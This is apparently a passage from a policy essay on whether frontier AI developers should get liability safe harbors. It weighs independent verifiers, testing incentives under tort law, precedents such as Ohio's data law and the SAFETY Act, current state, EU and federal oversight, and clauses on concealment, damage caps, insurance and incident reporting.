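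The department would do better to check the verifiers' work directly. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this approach with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, many of whom reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

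The experiment can't separate the effects of its parts, and measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI safety plan. Still, a drafter could copy the whole arrangement by having a regulator assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The FRONTIER Act contains only one part of it, which would let the department order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. The developer would still hire the verifier.

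Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The bill would make developers and verifiers keep the assessments and supporting materials for at least five years, but that doesn't help if nobody recorded at the time why the company dismissed a worrying test result.

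### When testing makes a developer easier to sue

The law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to attach legal benefits to safety work. Society depends heavily on developers to find the dangers of their own models, but the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from looking or from disclosing what they find.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a $2 billion disaster, and victims would have a 30 percent chance of proving that the developer was careless. The developer expects to pay $6 million. It then tests the model, finds a weakness and partly fixes it, cutting the chance of disaster to 0.6 percent. But the test report shows that the developer knew about the danger, so the victims' chance of winning rises to 80 percent. The developer now expects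 to pay $9.6 million. Testing and partly fixing the model lowered the expected harm from $20 million to $12 million but left the developer worse off.

A safe harbor for developers that test thoroughly and report what they find would remove that penalty. An unconditional shield would also remove it, but would give developers no legal reason to run the test, which is a good argument for a conditional shield.

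It is a weaker argument for having a shield at all. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main basis for AI liability and concludes that the country urgently needs regulation in advance, with government institutions or neutral experts ensuring that developers investigate risks. A law could require the test without offering immunity. It could also stop plaintiffs from using the test report as proof of negligence, while letting them rely on other evidence. American courts already treat repairs this way. If a shop fixes a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent.

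The size of the problem is also uncertain. A developer that never tests for an obvious danger may be negligent for that reason alone. Leading developers already publish long accounts of dangerous behavior they have found in their own models, although outsiders can't know what they decided not to investigate.

### Less discovery, and standards that go out of date

A safe harbor that encourages testing may also keep the results out of court. Remington's internal records about its rifle trigger became public because injured people sued. If a developer could end a case at the start by producing a certificate, the hospital suing it would never learn whether the developer had misled the certifier.

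Verifiers could replace some of what discovery does. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would see unredacted records before anyone was hurt, and federal officials could demand the same material. The public would see only redacted reports and couldn't use freedom-of-information law to get the rest from the government. Verifiers would also review a whole company, whereas a plaintiff's lawyer may spend years finding out why one safeguard failed. A drafter could preserve part of the lawyer's investigation by allowing discovery, before a judge dismisses the case, on whether the developer met the conditions.

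Conditions can also become obsolete. Ball estimates that an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. He notes that lawmakers wrote many legal thresholds before developers began improving models through heavy additional training, and that those thresholds would have missed some of the most advanced models. The July FRONTIER Act could have the same problem. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law would not cover them.

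King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing verifiers avoids locking technical standards into law. The bill would make applicants explain how their methods would keep up with the technology, and a verifier would lose its license if its methods became obsolete. But developers want a safe harbor partly because they can read its conditions in advance, so it gives them less certainty the more often verifiers change their methods.

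### Two conditional shields already in force

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 protects businesses from some lawsuits after hackers steal their data. If customers sue a business for having unreasonably weak security, it has a complete defense to their tort claims if it followed a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. The listed frameworks include one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The law partly solves the problem of outdated standards by giving businesses a year to catch up when a framework changes. The institute published a major revision of its framework in February 2024, so businesses using that framework had until February 2025. A year may be reasonable for office computers, but an AI developer could release several models in that time.

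Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021, but the effect of these laws on security is largely unknown. Ohio doesn't make businesses register their programs, so nobody can count how many adopted one because of the law. Court decisions applying the defense are rare, perhaps because suits over stolen data often settle or fail for other reasons. A legislature that wants better evidence should require developers to declare when they start relying on a safe harbor, so that researchers can compare their incidents before and after.

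The SAFETY Act of 2002 more closely resembles a shield for AI catastrophes. Congress worried that companies wouldn't sell anti-terrorism products if one attack could expose them to ruinous lawsuits. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review its product. The first level of approval limits the company's liability for a terrorist attack to the amount of insurance the department makes it carry. A higher level, which requires evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended, creates a presumption that the company isn't liable at all. Plaintiffs can overcome that presumption only by showing that the company committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave the department information.

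The department has approved many hundreds of products and services, including bomb detectors, security guards and stadium security plans, which shows that companies will submit to a government review in return for protection. Whether the review made anyone safer is hard to measure, because terrorist attacks on approved sites are so rare. The safety effect of an AI shield limited to catastrophes would be hard to measure for the same reason.

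The act's main test came after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017. MGM Resorts, which owned both the concert grounds and the hotel he fired from, sued more than 1,000 victims in 2018, asking courts to declare that it owed them nothing. MGM relied on the approval that the concert's security contractor held. It later agreed to settle for up to $800 million, before any court had decided whether the act applied. An AI bill should therefore say whether a developer's certificate also protects the companies that use its model.

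### The oversight that exists now

The new state AI laws give regulators much less power than the FDA has over vaccines.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is small for the companies the law covers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. These frameworks are useful, but neither law requires state approval before a model's release or an outside audit of the developer's claims.

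Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so a shield that took effect earlier could not rely on them at first. A yearly audit could also miss a model that the developer released in February and replaced in August.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026). This resembles the FDA's authority over a vaccine already on the market. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing on models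 not yet on the market. An incident like the Hugging Face attack may fall within that exemption. American victims also can't count on a European regulator to protect them.

Federal oversight of AI in the United States was growing quickly by late 2026, though not mainly through statutes. Legis1 describes Executive Order 14409 as creating a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release models to critical infrastructure partners. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford think would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

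Federal review of AI models may be the nearest American equivalent to vaccine licensing, but a president can end it without Congress, while a statutory shield would stay in force. Developers could then have immunity with nobody checking their models. A drafter who relies on federal review should make the shield end if the review does.

A shield that depends on state oversight could also fail if federal law blocks that oversight. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, and Trahan's summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Hashim and colleagues say the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

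### Clauses that prevent particular failures

A developer might pass an audit by hiding a bad test result. The bill can deter this by ending protection for any developer that conceals material information from an auditor or regulator. The Vaccine Act has a similar but narrower rule for warnings. The developer should lose its protection even if the hidden result had nothing to do with the injury the victim is suing over. Otherwise a developer that hid ten problems might lose its protection for only one of them. Victims also need a way to learn of the concealment, so this clause works best with whistleblower protection and limited discovery.

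A high enough ceiling on damages preserves some of the compensation and deterrence that full immunity removes, but a low one makes a rich company behave as if it were judgment-proof. In the worked example, the rich developer would choose the $50 million safety program only if the ceiling was above $1.3 billion. With a ceiling between $800 million and $1.3 billion, it would spend $20 million on safety, and with a lower one it would spend nothing.

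A ceiling also doesn't guarantee that the developer can pay. Compulsory insurance does, at least up to the amount of coverage. The SAFETY Act requires insurance, but only as much as companies can buy without unreasonably raising the price of their products. A similar rule for AI might secure very little coverage, since some insurers are already excluding AI from general policies. If the damage from an accident at an American nuclear plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Under such a rule, AI developers would have a financial reason to worry about careless rivals.

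If a certificate expires whenever the developer substantially changes the model, the developer can't use an old audit to protect a new product. SAFETY Act approvals last five to eight years, which is far too long for AI. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. A safe harbor could suspend immunity from the date of that report.

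An expiry date for the whole shield would force Congress to look at the results before renewing it. For a generation, the health department neglected its duty to promote safer vaccines, while the manufacturers kept their immunity. A shield that ends unless Congress votes again would be harder to prolong than one that an official can renew alone, as the health department has repeatedly done with its declaration protecting COVID-19 products.

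Without lawsuits, the public may never hear about a near miss or learn that several companies have the same problem. Incident reporting can fill part of this gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if people were in imminent danger. The 72 hours would start only when the developer had learned enough to believe that an incident had happened, so a company that didn't monitor its models could avoid reporting. A safe harbor should therefore also require developers to monitor their models.

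The drafter must also decide whether victims can use incident reports in court. If they can, developers may write as little as possible, which is Ramakrishnan's concern. If they can't, victims may lose their best evidence. One compromise would bar victims from using the report itself to prove carelessness, but let them obtain the logs and messages it was based on.
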